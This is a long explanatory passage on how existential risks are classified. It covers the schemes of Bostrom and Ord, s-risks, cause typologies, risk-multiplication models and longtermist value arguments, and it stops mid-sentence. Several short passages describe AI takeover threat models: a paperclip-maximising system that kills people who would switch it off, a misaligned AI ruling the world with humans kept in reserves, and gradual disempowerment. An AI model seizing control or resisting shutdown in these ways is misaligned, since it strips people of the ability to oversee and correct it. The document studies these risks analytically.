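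### Ord's three outcomes

Ord describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and classifies catastrophes by what gets locked in. Extinction locks in a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia locks in a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value. According to the EA Forum's entry on existential catastrophe, a collapse must be global and irreversible to count as one.

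Ord divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias gives examples of each:

- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but each person obeys for fear of the others.
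- Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- Most people want a desired dystopia, but they are wrong about its value. They might hand everything over to machines that turn out not to be conscious.

This division is useful because the three kinds call for different remedies. People in an undesired dystopia need a way to coordinate, and those in an enforced one need a way to resist. Neither helps in a desired dystopia, where people would first have to discover that something was wrong.

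It is less clear when a collapse or dystopia counts as unrecoverable. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* questions whether any realistic resource shortage or totalitarian regime would be so final that someone maximising expected value should give up. The objection is stronger over long periods, since a regime with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each century has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion. But extinction might follow the regime's fall. "Unrecoverable" is therefore best read to mean that humanity has very little chance of reaching a good future, whether or not the regime lasts.

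### How the schemes line up

| Outcome | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies suddenly, before maturity | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Humanity dies out slowly, before maturity | No clear class | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse |
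| Civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) | No clear class |
| Progress stops far below maturity | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Dystopia, if the result has little value |
| A mature civilisation never uses its technology well | Shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | Dystopia |
| A mature civilisation is bound to decay | Whimper | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | Depends on what is left |
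| Aliens slowly conquer a thriving mature civilisation | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Depends on what is left |
| A sudden disaster kills a thriving mature civilisation | Bang | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

The rows for mature civilisations assume that they are also posthuman. The 2002 classes depend partly on speed, so a slow extinction does not clearly fit any of them. But Bostrom did not apply the speed criterion strictly. He left a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely to kill everyone, not because it was too slow. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that a catastrophe can unfold slowly, and cites Ord's discussion of climate change, where the main worry is not that humanity will end this century.

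The 2013 classes depend on timing relative to technological maturity, so the same sudden disaster belongs to a different class before and after that point. Ord's classes depend only on the final state. This makes them easier to remember, but it puts a world wrecked by its own flaws in the same class as a world wrecked by aliens.

### Astronomical suffering

None of these schemes has a class for futures worse than extinction. Many such futures would fall under flawed realization or dystopia, alongside futures that are merely disappointing. Writers on "s-risks" (risks of astronomical suffering) give them their own category. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by how the suffering comes about.

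Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of something else. Factory farming produces suffering in this way, since nobody needs the animals to suffer, but the miserable conditions keep meat cheap. Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already happened, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than today's total. Future economies might use artificial minds that learn through something like pain. An advanced AI system might run vast numbers of simulations of minds that can suffer, to study psychology or predict what others will do. People might also create such minds for entertainment.

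In agential s-risks, someone intends the harm. The motive might be sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. In an escalating war, one side might try to make the other yield by threatening to bring about the worst outcome it can. Baumann considers these risks especially grave when powerful individuals have malevolent traits such as psychopathy.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, wild animals might be suffering from hunger, disease and predation on many planets. But if humans spread wild animals through space, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental. He worries least about natural s-risks, because there is little evidence that such suffering is common in the universe.

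Sources differ on where to draw the line between incidental and agential s-risks. Baumann classes suffering caused by indifference as incidental, but 80,000 Hours' summary of the typology lists indifference to other groups as a source of agential s-risks. The difference matters in practice because a law that restrains sadists might do nothing about a profitable industry whose owners are indifferent to the suffering it causes.

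S-risks and existential risks overlap, but neither category contains the other. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, notes that a future can contain vast suffering alongside many fortunate lives and still count as an s-risk. If the best possible future is worth 1,000 and extinction 0, a future with 900 units of happiness and 100 of suffering has a net value of 800. On the total view, humanity has then achieved most of its potential and there has been no existential catastrophe, even though the 100 units of suffering might represent trillions of lives in torment.

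Another reason for a separate class is that reducing one risk may increase the other. Large-scale space settlement might protect humanity from extinction, but Knutsson lists it among the factors that could make s-risks more likely or more severe. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that do not raise the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. He reasons that it is especially wrong to expose someone to extreme suffering without their consent so that someone else can enjoy a pure benefit. For example, a driver may speed slightly to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

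The case for naming s-risks separately does not depend on Knutsson's doubt that positive value exists at all, which few people would share. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Baumann's work, argues that almost every plausible value system gives some reason to avoid astronomical suffering. Someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering still needs to distinguish a future worth −500 from one worth 0. Astronomical suffering can occur even in a future that Bostrom or Ord would count as a success, so it seems best to treat it as a further feature that any future may have.

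### Four hard cases

**Rich machines without consciousness.** In his 2013 paper, Bostrom classes a rich civilisation of unfeeling machines as unconsummated realization rather than extinction, because he counts intelligent machines from Earth as "humanity". It is a whimper on his 2002 scheme if competition slowly eliminated consciousness, and a shriek if the machines never had any. The EA Forum's entry treats it as a desired dystopia, although it is doubtful that beings without consciousness desire anything. It might be extinction on Ord's scheme if the machines do not count as our descendants. It is not an s-risk, because nobody suffers, and the EA Forum's entry adds that it may not be a catastrophe on views that focus on suffering.

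**A world regime that blocks technology.** Such a regime counts as a crunch in Bostrom's 2002 scheme and as plateauing in his 2013 scheme, if it takes over early enough. Bostrom imagines a religious or ecological movement that uses surveillance or mind control to make itself impossible to overthrow. If the regime took over a mature civilisation and wasted its opportunities, the outcome would be a shriek in the 2002 scheme and a flawed realization in the 2013 one. In Ord's scheme, whether the dystopia is enforced or desired depends on what its citizens want. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Bostrom cites, is disturbing partly because most of its citizens are content. The regime is an s-risk only if it causes suffering on a vast enough scale.

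**A happy Earth that never settles space.** In this scenario, everyone on Earth lives well until the planet becomes uninhabitable. If people never gain the ability to leave, Bostrom's 2013 scheme classifies this as plateauing, however happy they are. If they could leave easily but choose to stay, they may be technologically mature, and the outcome is a flawed realization only if they have lost most of the possible value and can no longer change course. In his 2002 scheme, it is a crunch if they never become posthuman, and perhaps a shriek if they do. In Ord's scheme, it can be a desired dystopia, but only if we judge its value against what people could have achieved in space. It is not an s-risk if almost nobody suffers, and Knutsson would have no reason to regret that more happy lives never began.

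Suppose a misaligned AI takes control of the world but protects a few million humans in comfortable reserves, as people protect pandas. The 2013 scheme counts the AI itself as Earth-originating intelligent life. If the AI reaches technological maturity and makes something valuable of the universe, there may be no existential catastrophe, even though humans have lost everything except their reserves. If it fills the universe with something worthless, the outcome is an unconsummated realization. If it holds technology far below maturity, the outcome is a plateau.

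In a note to his 2002 paper, Bostrom considers a similar case, in which a badly programmed superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely. He says the result would be a shriek unless the superintelligence was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. He calls the alternative a "whimper", but the note belongs to his list of crunches, so he probably meant "crunch". Ord's scheme gives more weight to the humans if we do not count the AI as a descendant. They are alive but no longer control their future, which suggests a dystopia, or a collapse if the reserves have no civilisation. They may even desire this outcome. The case is an s-risk only if the AI also creates enormous suffering, perhaps in its simulations.

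### Where a theory of value is needed

Bostrom points out that human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive definitions. Defining flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a value judgement. In Ord's scheme, only dystopia requires one. A survey could establish who wants to live in a given society, but not whether that society is a dystopia.

Bostrom drew the boundary differently in 2002. He said that the definition of a bang assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing, and that if not existing were better, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster. He had dropped this condition by 2013, which makes the class easier to apply.

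Someone who thinks the happy Earth is a fine future can therefore accept that it is a plateau but deny that this is a great loss. With an evaluative class, people can disagree about whether the catastrophe has happened at all. Some cases are easy. Bostrom expects general agreement that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, while leaving great technological powers unused, would be a flawed realization.

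Whether a delay in reaching a good future counts as an existential disaster depends on what one values. In 2002, Bostrom noted that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later could be an existential disaster, because most of them would be dead by then. He left open whether to accept that premise. In 2013, assuming that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists, he called a delay of several million years "brief".

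One response is to leave out the evaluative classes. In his 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledges irrecoverable collapse and "more esoteric dystopian scenarios", but uses "existential risk" for scenarios related to extinction. This narrower usage suits a scientific review, but it excludes most of the outcomes that Bostrom and Ord added.

Bostrom prefers to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effect. If we are unsure whether biodiversity matters in itself, but sure that losing it would not be good, we have some reason to prevent the loss. By the same reasoning, a future can pose an existential risk because we reasonably think it might be terrible, even if we know exactly what it will contain. This reasoning applies to the unconscious machines if we are confident that they add nothing good. It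 does not settle whether to leave the happy Earth, because one person fears that staying would lose almost all the value in the future, while another fears that leaving would spread suffering across the galaxy.

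## Classifying existential risks by cause and mechanism

Researchers also sort existential risks by cause, because different causes can require different preventive measures. Deflecting asteroids, for example, does not prevent laboratory leaks, even if either could kill everyone. The simplest classification separates natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, from risks that people create, such as nuclear war.

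The border between the two groups is blurred. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts natural pandemics with the human-caused risks, because how far a disease spreads depends on how people live and travel. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) counts them as natural because they start outside human control.

### Why natural risk is probably low

Humans and their close ancestors have survived natural hazards for a very long time, which suggests that the yearly risk of extinction from them is small. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival of the genus *Homo* to put that risk below 1 in 870,000.

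If the chance of extinction in any year is *r*, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*. The genus *Homo* is roughly two million years old. With a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, its chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in a billion, so we can rule out a risk that high. With a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, the chance is about 10%, which is low but not low enough to rule that risk out. Taking this second figure as an upper bound gives a risk of about 1 in 8,700 per century, and the true risk may be far lower.

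One objection is that the record was bound to show survival, because nobody would be here to examine it if the genus had died out. Other mammals provide a check, because we could study their fossils whether or not they survived. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies a similar rate of natural extinction.

ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that is harder to answer. Early humans did not depend on power grids or a global food trade, so an eruption they survived might do more damage today. We also cannot use the record to estimate the chance of an unrecoverable collapse, because civilisation did not exist for almost all of those two million years.

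Direct evidence about particular hazards is also fairly reassuring. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, but volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone.

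We have no comparable record for the dangers people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and even if they carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving this long.

### Estimates by cause

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each cause would bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

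| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
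| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the causes are independent, the separate figures combine to about 18%, which fits Ord's total. He offered them only as a guide to "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a 2017 assessment that called extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Ord's figures may be higher partly because they cover permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction.

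Other researchers have surveyed many people instead of relying on one person's judgement. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risk gave a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put at least a 10% chance on advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad.

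The Forecasting Research Institute obtained much lower figures in a 2022 tournament, in which participants debated and revised their forecasts. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 1%. Nobody knows how well skill at predicting next year's events carries over to forecasts about the next century.

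ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review gives no total of its own. He explains that the probabilities of extinction risks are hard to estimate because these risks involve extremely rare events, unprecedented developments or several interacting threats. We can be more confident that human-caused risk exceeds natural risk than we can be in any single estimate. Even the superforecasters' 1% is almost ninety times the bound on natural risk from the survival record.

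### Systems, spread and failures of prevention

Hazards with different causes can kill people in the same way. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes each scenario by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the human failures that allow it to happen. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the climate, the cells of the human body and the food supply. After an asteroid impact, dust might spread through the atmosphere and block the sunlight, causing the food system to fail. The human failure would be the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid.

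This approach helps identify measures that would work against several hazards. Supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could also block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help in all three cases. Someone considering hazards one at a time could easily undervalue it. But as Avin and colleagues acknowledge, a measure that addresses several risks is not automatically a priority, because its cost and effectiveness matter too.

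Human failures occur at several levels. If a virus escapes from a laboratory, a scientist may have misjudged the danger, the laboratory may have had too few staff, and international inspectors may have failed to notice. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Avin and colleagues tabulate systems and means of spread for eight scenarios but leave out human failures, because including them would split each scenario into many smaller ones.

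### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to spectacular events. They adapt a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human society, and exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake threatens a city if the buildings are weak and the city lies in an earthquake zone.

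They sort both vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise. The following examples are all vulnerabilities:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human. We need air, water and food almost continuously.
- Passive vulnerabilities come from failing to act. The world has no working defence against asteroids.
- Active vulnerabilities come from things people have built or organised badly, such as a food supply that depends on a few uniform crops.
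- Intentional vulnerabilities are deliberate. A nuclear power may keep its missiles ready to launch on warning, accepting a higher risk of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence.

Liu and colleagues argue that a hazard big enough to kill everyone is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. A much smaller shock might be enough if society were fragile. The decline might also be slow and undramatic, so they call such a catastrophe a "boring apocalypse". They also worry that politicians will seize on a simple technical fix, such as faster vaccine production, and neglect the weaknesses that remain.

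Nobody could put numbers into this formula, and the categories are less clear than they look. For example, the chapter lists supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence under exposure, although both seem to be hazards. The practical point is still sound. Governments can decide how much food to store even though they cannot stop a volcano from erupting.

### Three stages and three defences

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the path to extinction into stages. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale, and then either kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to last. Prevention stops catastrophes from starting, response stops them from becoming global, and resilience keeps humanity going if prevention and response both fail.

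They classify the origin of human-caused risks by how many people it takes to cause the harm and whether those people foresee or intend it. Some of the examples here are theirs.

| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but unintended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen risk: a new technology behaves unexpectedly | Accident: an engineered virus escapes | Malicious risk: terrorists release a virus |
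| **Many people** | Latent risk: people burn fossil fuels before anyone knows the effects | Commons risk: people know the effects but fail to cut emissions together | Conflict risk: a war |

Risks also differ in how their damage becomes global. The effects of a large asteroid impact are global from the start. A nuclear war becomes global through what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call leverage, in which a few people can set off enormous destruction in very few steps. A pandemic cascades through a long series of small steps, which gives people more chances to stop it, especially early on.

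Killing everyone is harder still. A catastrophe might reach everywhere people could live, like a deadly burst of radiation from space. It might spread from person to person, like a virus, although it would then have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples. Or someone, perhaps an AI system, might deliberately hunt down the survivors. A catastrophe could also kill people indirectly, by ruining their environment or removing an ability they need to survive in the long run.

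The probability *p* that a given risk causes extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If each is 10%, the total is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the total to 0.05%.

Reducing any one of the three probabilities lowers the total risk by the same proportion. If *c* is 50%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 2%, the total is again 0.1%. Reducing *c* by one percentage point, to 49%, lowers the total by a fiftieth, while reducing *e* by one percentage point, to 1%, halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability the available money could halve the most times. They expect a large budget to be best spread over all three defences, since the cheapest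 improvements to each soon run out. Large asteroid impacts are an exception because an impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

Halving *c* and halving *e* reduce the risk of extinction equally, but only halving *c* also halves the chance of catastrophes that kill millions of people without threatening the species. Anyone who also cares about those victims has an extra reason to favour prevention.

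### When the multiplication misleads

The formula is correct only if *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier defences have already failed. Average failure rates may differ from these probabilities because the same conditions can weaken all three defences at once.

Suppose the great powers are equally likely to be at peace or at war. Each defence fails 2% of the time in peace and 18% of the time in war, or 10% on average. Multiplying the averages gives 0.1%, but the correct calculation treats peace and war separately:

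- Peace: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008%
- War: 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.58%
- Average of the two: 0.29%

The true risk is almost three times the risk calculated from the averages. If a catastrophe has started, there is a 90% chance that the great powers are at war, so the response is more likely than usual to fail as well.

In this example, war is what Ord calls a risk factor, because it raises existential risk even if it would never destroy humanity by itself. Guaranteeing peace would remove more than 99% of the risk in the example, though real figures would be far less tidy. A security factor lowers existential risk, as effective international institutions might. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to work on particular hazards or on the conditions behind them.

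Strengthening one defence can weaken another. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also disable the defences against the next. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened when two planes collided on a runway at Tenerife. An attack at another airport had diverted so many planes there that they blocked the usual taxiing routes.

The model covers only extinction, so it leaves out a dystopia that lasts as long as humanity would have anyway.

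### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but he considered whether the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will eventually face almost certain devastation unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. He describes four types of vulnerability:

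| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can destroy its rival's weapons before the rival can retaliate |
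| Type-2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to emissions than it really is |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody discovers in time | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment creates exotic particles that convert ordinary matter into more of themselves |

Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes the death of 15% of the world's population, so a black ball need not cause an existential catastrophe.

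His remedies are controversial. Preventing an "easy nukes" disaster might require a state to watch everyone closely enough to stop the one person in a million who would set off a bomb. Liu and colleagues note that such AI surveillance could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but could also give a totalitarian regime accurate information about whom to repress. If the regime became impossible to overthrow, the remedy would itself have caused an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis is therefore a weak argument for mass surveillance unless someone can show that the technology is more dangerous than the surveillance.

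### Slow and combined causes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. In the usual decisive scenario, someone gives a harmless goal, such as making paperclips, to a single superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any human. The system seizes resources and kills the people who might switch it off, because both steps help it make more paperclips. In the accumulative scenario, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over a long period, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society never recovers.

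Her example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040. Fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another slide into war.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without any permanent loss to humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Her reply makes a global collapse more believable but gives no reason to expect it to be permanent. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, because the world economy recovered.

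She is more convincing when she argues that researchers should study how social harms add up. Critics might object that nobody could predict such complicated interactions. She answers that this is a reason to watch for early signs of instability, though she acknowledges that identifying them is still an open problem.

The contrast she draws with Ord is less sharp than it appears. She quotes his remark that an existential catastrophe is a "single decisive event", but such an event can have many causes that build up slowly. The blackout in her story might be such an event.

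*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen slowly, without a blackout or collapse. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI systems took over most of these roles, institutions could keep running, and even grow richer, while serving people's interests less and less. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their influence to win laws that sped up the replacement of people. People could lose control in this way without any AI system rebelling, and they might never regain it.

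The argument depends on whether people would use their remaining power in time. They would probably notice they were losing influence, but a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. The scenario is therefore as much a coordination problem as a technical one.

Slow, combined causes do not fit well into a list of separate hazards. Suppose humanity could survive a global famine or a worldwide cyberattack, but not both at once. If each has an independent 10% chance of happening this century, the chance of both is 1%. Preventing either one would remove that whole 1%. A list that counts the full 1% under each hazard therefore adds up to 2%, twice the true figure, while a list limited to hazards that could wipe out humanity on their own leaves the risk out entirely.

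Some mass extinctions seem to have had several causes. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit an environment that huge volcanic eruptions had already damaged. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that disease would most plausibly cause human extinction in combination with other factors. Still, he thinks extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several threats combined. Combined causes may therefore matter more for collapse and loss of control than for extinction.

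### One case under each scheme

Imagine two great powers are at war. A military laboratory in one of them has made a virus deadlier and more contagious, and the virus escapes after the army sends half the trained staff to the front. Both governments censor news of the outbreak. Soldiers and refugees carry the virus abroad, where the war has already disrupted supplies of food and medicine.

| Scheme | How it classifies the case | Action it suggests |
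|---|---|---|
| Natural or human-caused | Human-caused | Restrict research on dangerous viruses |
| Ord | An engineered pandemic, with war as a risk factor | Reduce the chance of war between great powers, as well as the chance of a leak |
| Avin and colleagues | The virus damages the human body and then the health and food systems; travel spreads it; poor staffing and weak monitoring let it escape | Staff and inspect laboratories properly |
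| Liu and colleagues | The virus is the hazard, distrust and weak institutions are vulnerabilities, and the weapons programme is an intentional exposure | Close the programme and keep health agencies cooperating during wars |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | An accident that cascades and that people carry with them | Improve laboratory safety, detect outbreaks early and build isolated refuges |
| Bostrom | Closest to Type-2a, if rivalry drives states to develop and use such weapons | Strengthen global governance |
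| Kasirzadeh, applied beyond AI | Decisive if the virus would have been enough on its own; accumulative if the war had first made society fragile | Monitor how fragile society is becoming, as well as individual threats |

If terrorists had released the virus on purpose, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call it a malicious risk, and it would be closer to Bostrom's Type-1. Policing would then matter more than the army's safety rules. Early detection and isolated refuges would help in either case.

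## The argument from the size of the future

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, but he expected most people to think the opposite.

If we count only deaths, the majority is right, because the 99% war kills 7.92 billion of the eight billion people alive today and killing everyone adds another 80 million. Parfit was also counting what comes afterwards. In the passage Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, Parfit points out that the Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If those billion years were a day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second.

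If the survivors of the 99% war would recover completely, and each good life that never begins is a loss equal to one death, then Parfit is right as long as more than 7.84 billion people would have lived later, which is fewer than are alive now. His claim therefore holds even without an astronomically large future, provided that recovery is likely. If the 99% war had a 50% chance of ending civilisation for good, going from peace to that war would already lose half of the future in expectation, and that gap would be the larger one however many people might have lived later.

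### What people think when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a version of Parfit's question. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

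Different groups saw different versions of the question. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking judged extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People die (control) | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
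| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors recover and go on to a long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the control version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37% in the control version to 77% in the happy-future version. The researchers also surveyed 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% agreed with Parfit even in the control version.

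Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The reminder supports this, since it more than doubled the share in both countries. The happy-future version is harder to interpret because it changed two things. Participants read about a better future and were also told that the survivors would recover, whereas those given the reminder were told only that the survivors could recover. Some of the rise from 50% to 77% may be due to the certainty of recovery. Many people who at first disagree with Parfit seem not to have considered the future at all, though these results don't establish whether he was right.

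People can think extinction is likely and bad without making its prevention society's highest priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American participant gave extinction a 5% chance this century, and the median Chinese participant 15%. The median American participant said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

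In one experiment, the researchers first asked some participants the same question about a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median answer for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not lead people to give extinction more priority over healthcare, education and other issues. A short course in expected value did not change their priorities either. People who rely on expected value to argue for preventing extinction will therefore have to defend the method as well as explain it.

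### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses while the stars shine on empty space. His more cautious calculation goes as follows:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars (1 followed by 13 zeros).
- If about 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time.
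- If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling it costs 10²³ lives, or more than 10 trillion lives per second.

The loss is far greater if conscious minds can run on computers. Bostrom estimates that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time, and each second of delay would mean around 10²⁹ fewer lives.

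Bostrom argues that people who accept the total view should focus on safety rather than on speeding up technology, even though these figures seem to give them an overwhelming reason to speed it up. Galaxies last for billions of years, but the delays we can realistically affect last years or decades. If the future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as a delay of 10 million years. It would then be worth waiting ten years for any reduction in risk greater than 1 in 100 million.

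However, waiting helps only if it makes us safer. If humanity spent those ten years exposed to nuclear war and pandemics and learned nothing, the delay would increase the risk.

The argument also changes on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today could live to see space settled, Bostrom says, extinction would be bad because it would shorten some six billion lives by about 40 years each. That would be a huge disaster, but of roughly the same order as world poverty and disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will live long enough to benefit. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have reason to want space settled quickly as well as safely, because people will die of old age before it happens.

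### Small reductions in risk

In 2013, Bostrom calculated what a tiny reduction in existential risk would be worth. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He imagined reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

This is 100 million lives, from a change in probability too small for anyone to measure. His larger estimate, which includes minds run on computers, is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being right and imagines reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

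0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, which understates his own figure by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his argument, since either number far exceeds anything we could achieve for people alive today. But many people will distrust a method whose conclusion stays the same despite an error of that size, and whether we should act on such small probabilities is a serious problem for the whole approach.

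### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill try to show that the conclusion holds even with much smaller numbers. The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). The 2021 version distinguishes two theses.

Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about the value of our options. It holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the parallel claim about what we ought to do, and requires a further argument about duty. The far future here begins about a century from now, and "good" means expected good, given what we know when we decide.

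The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual should spend money, and which career a person should choose. Their argument has four main premises:

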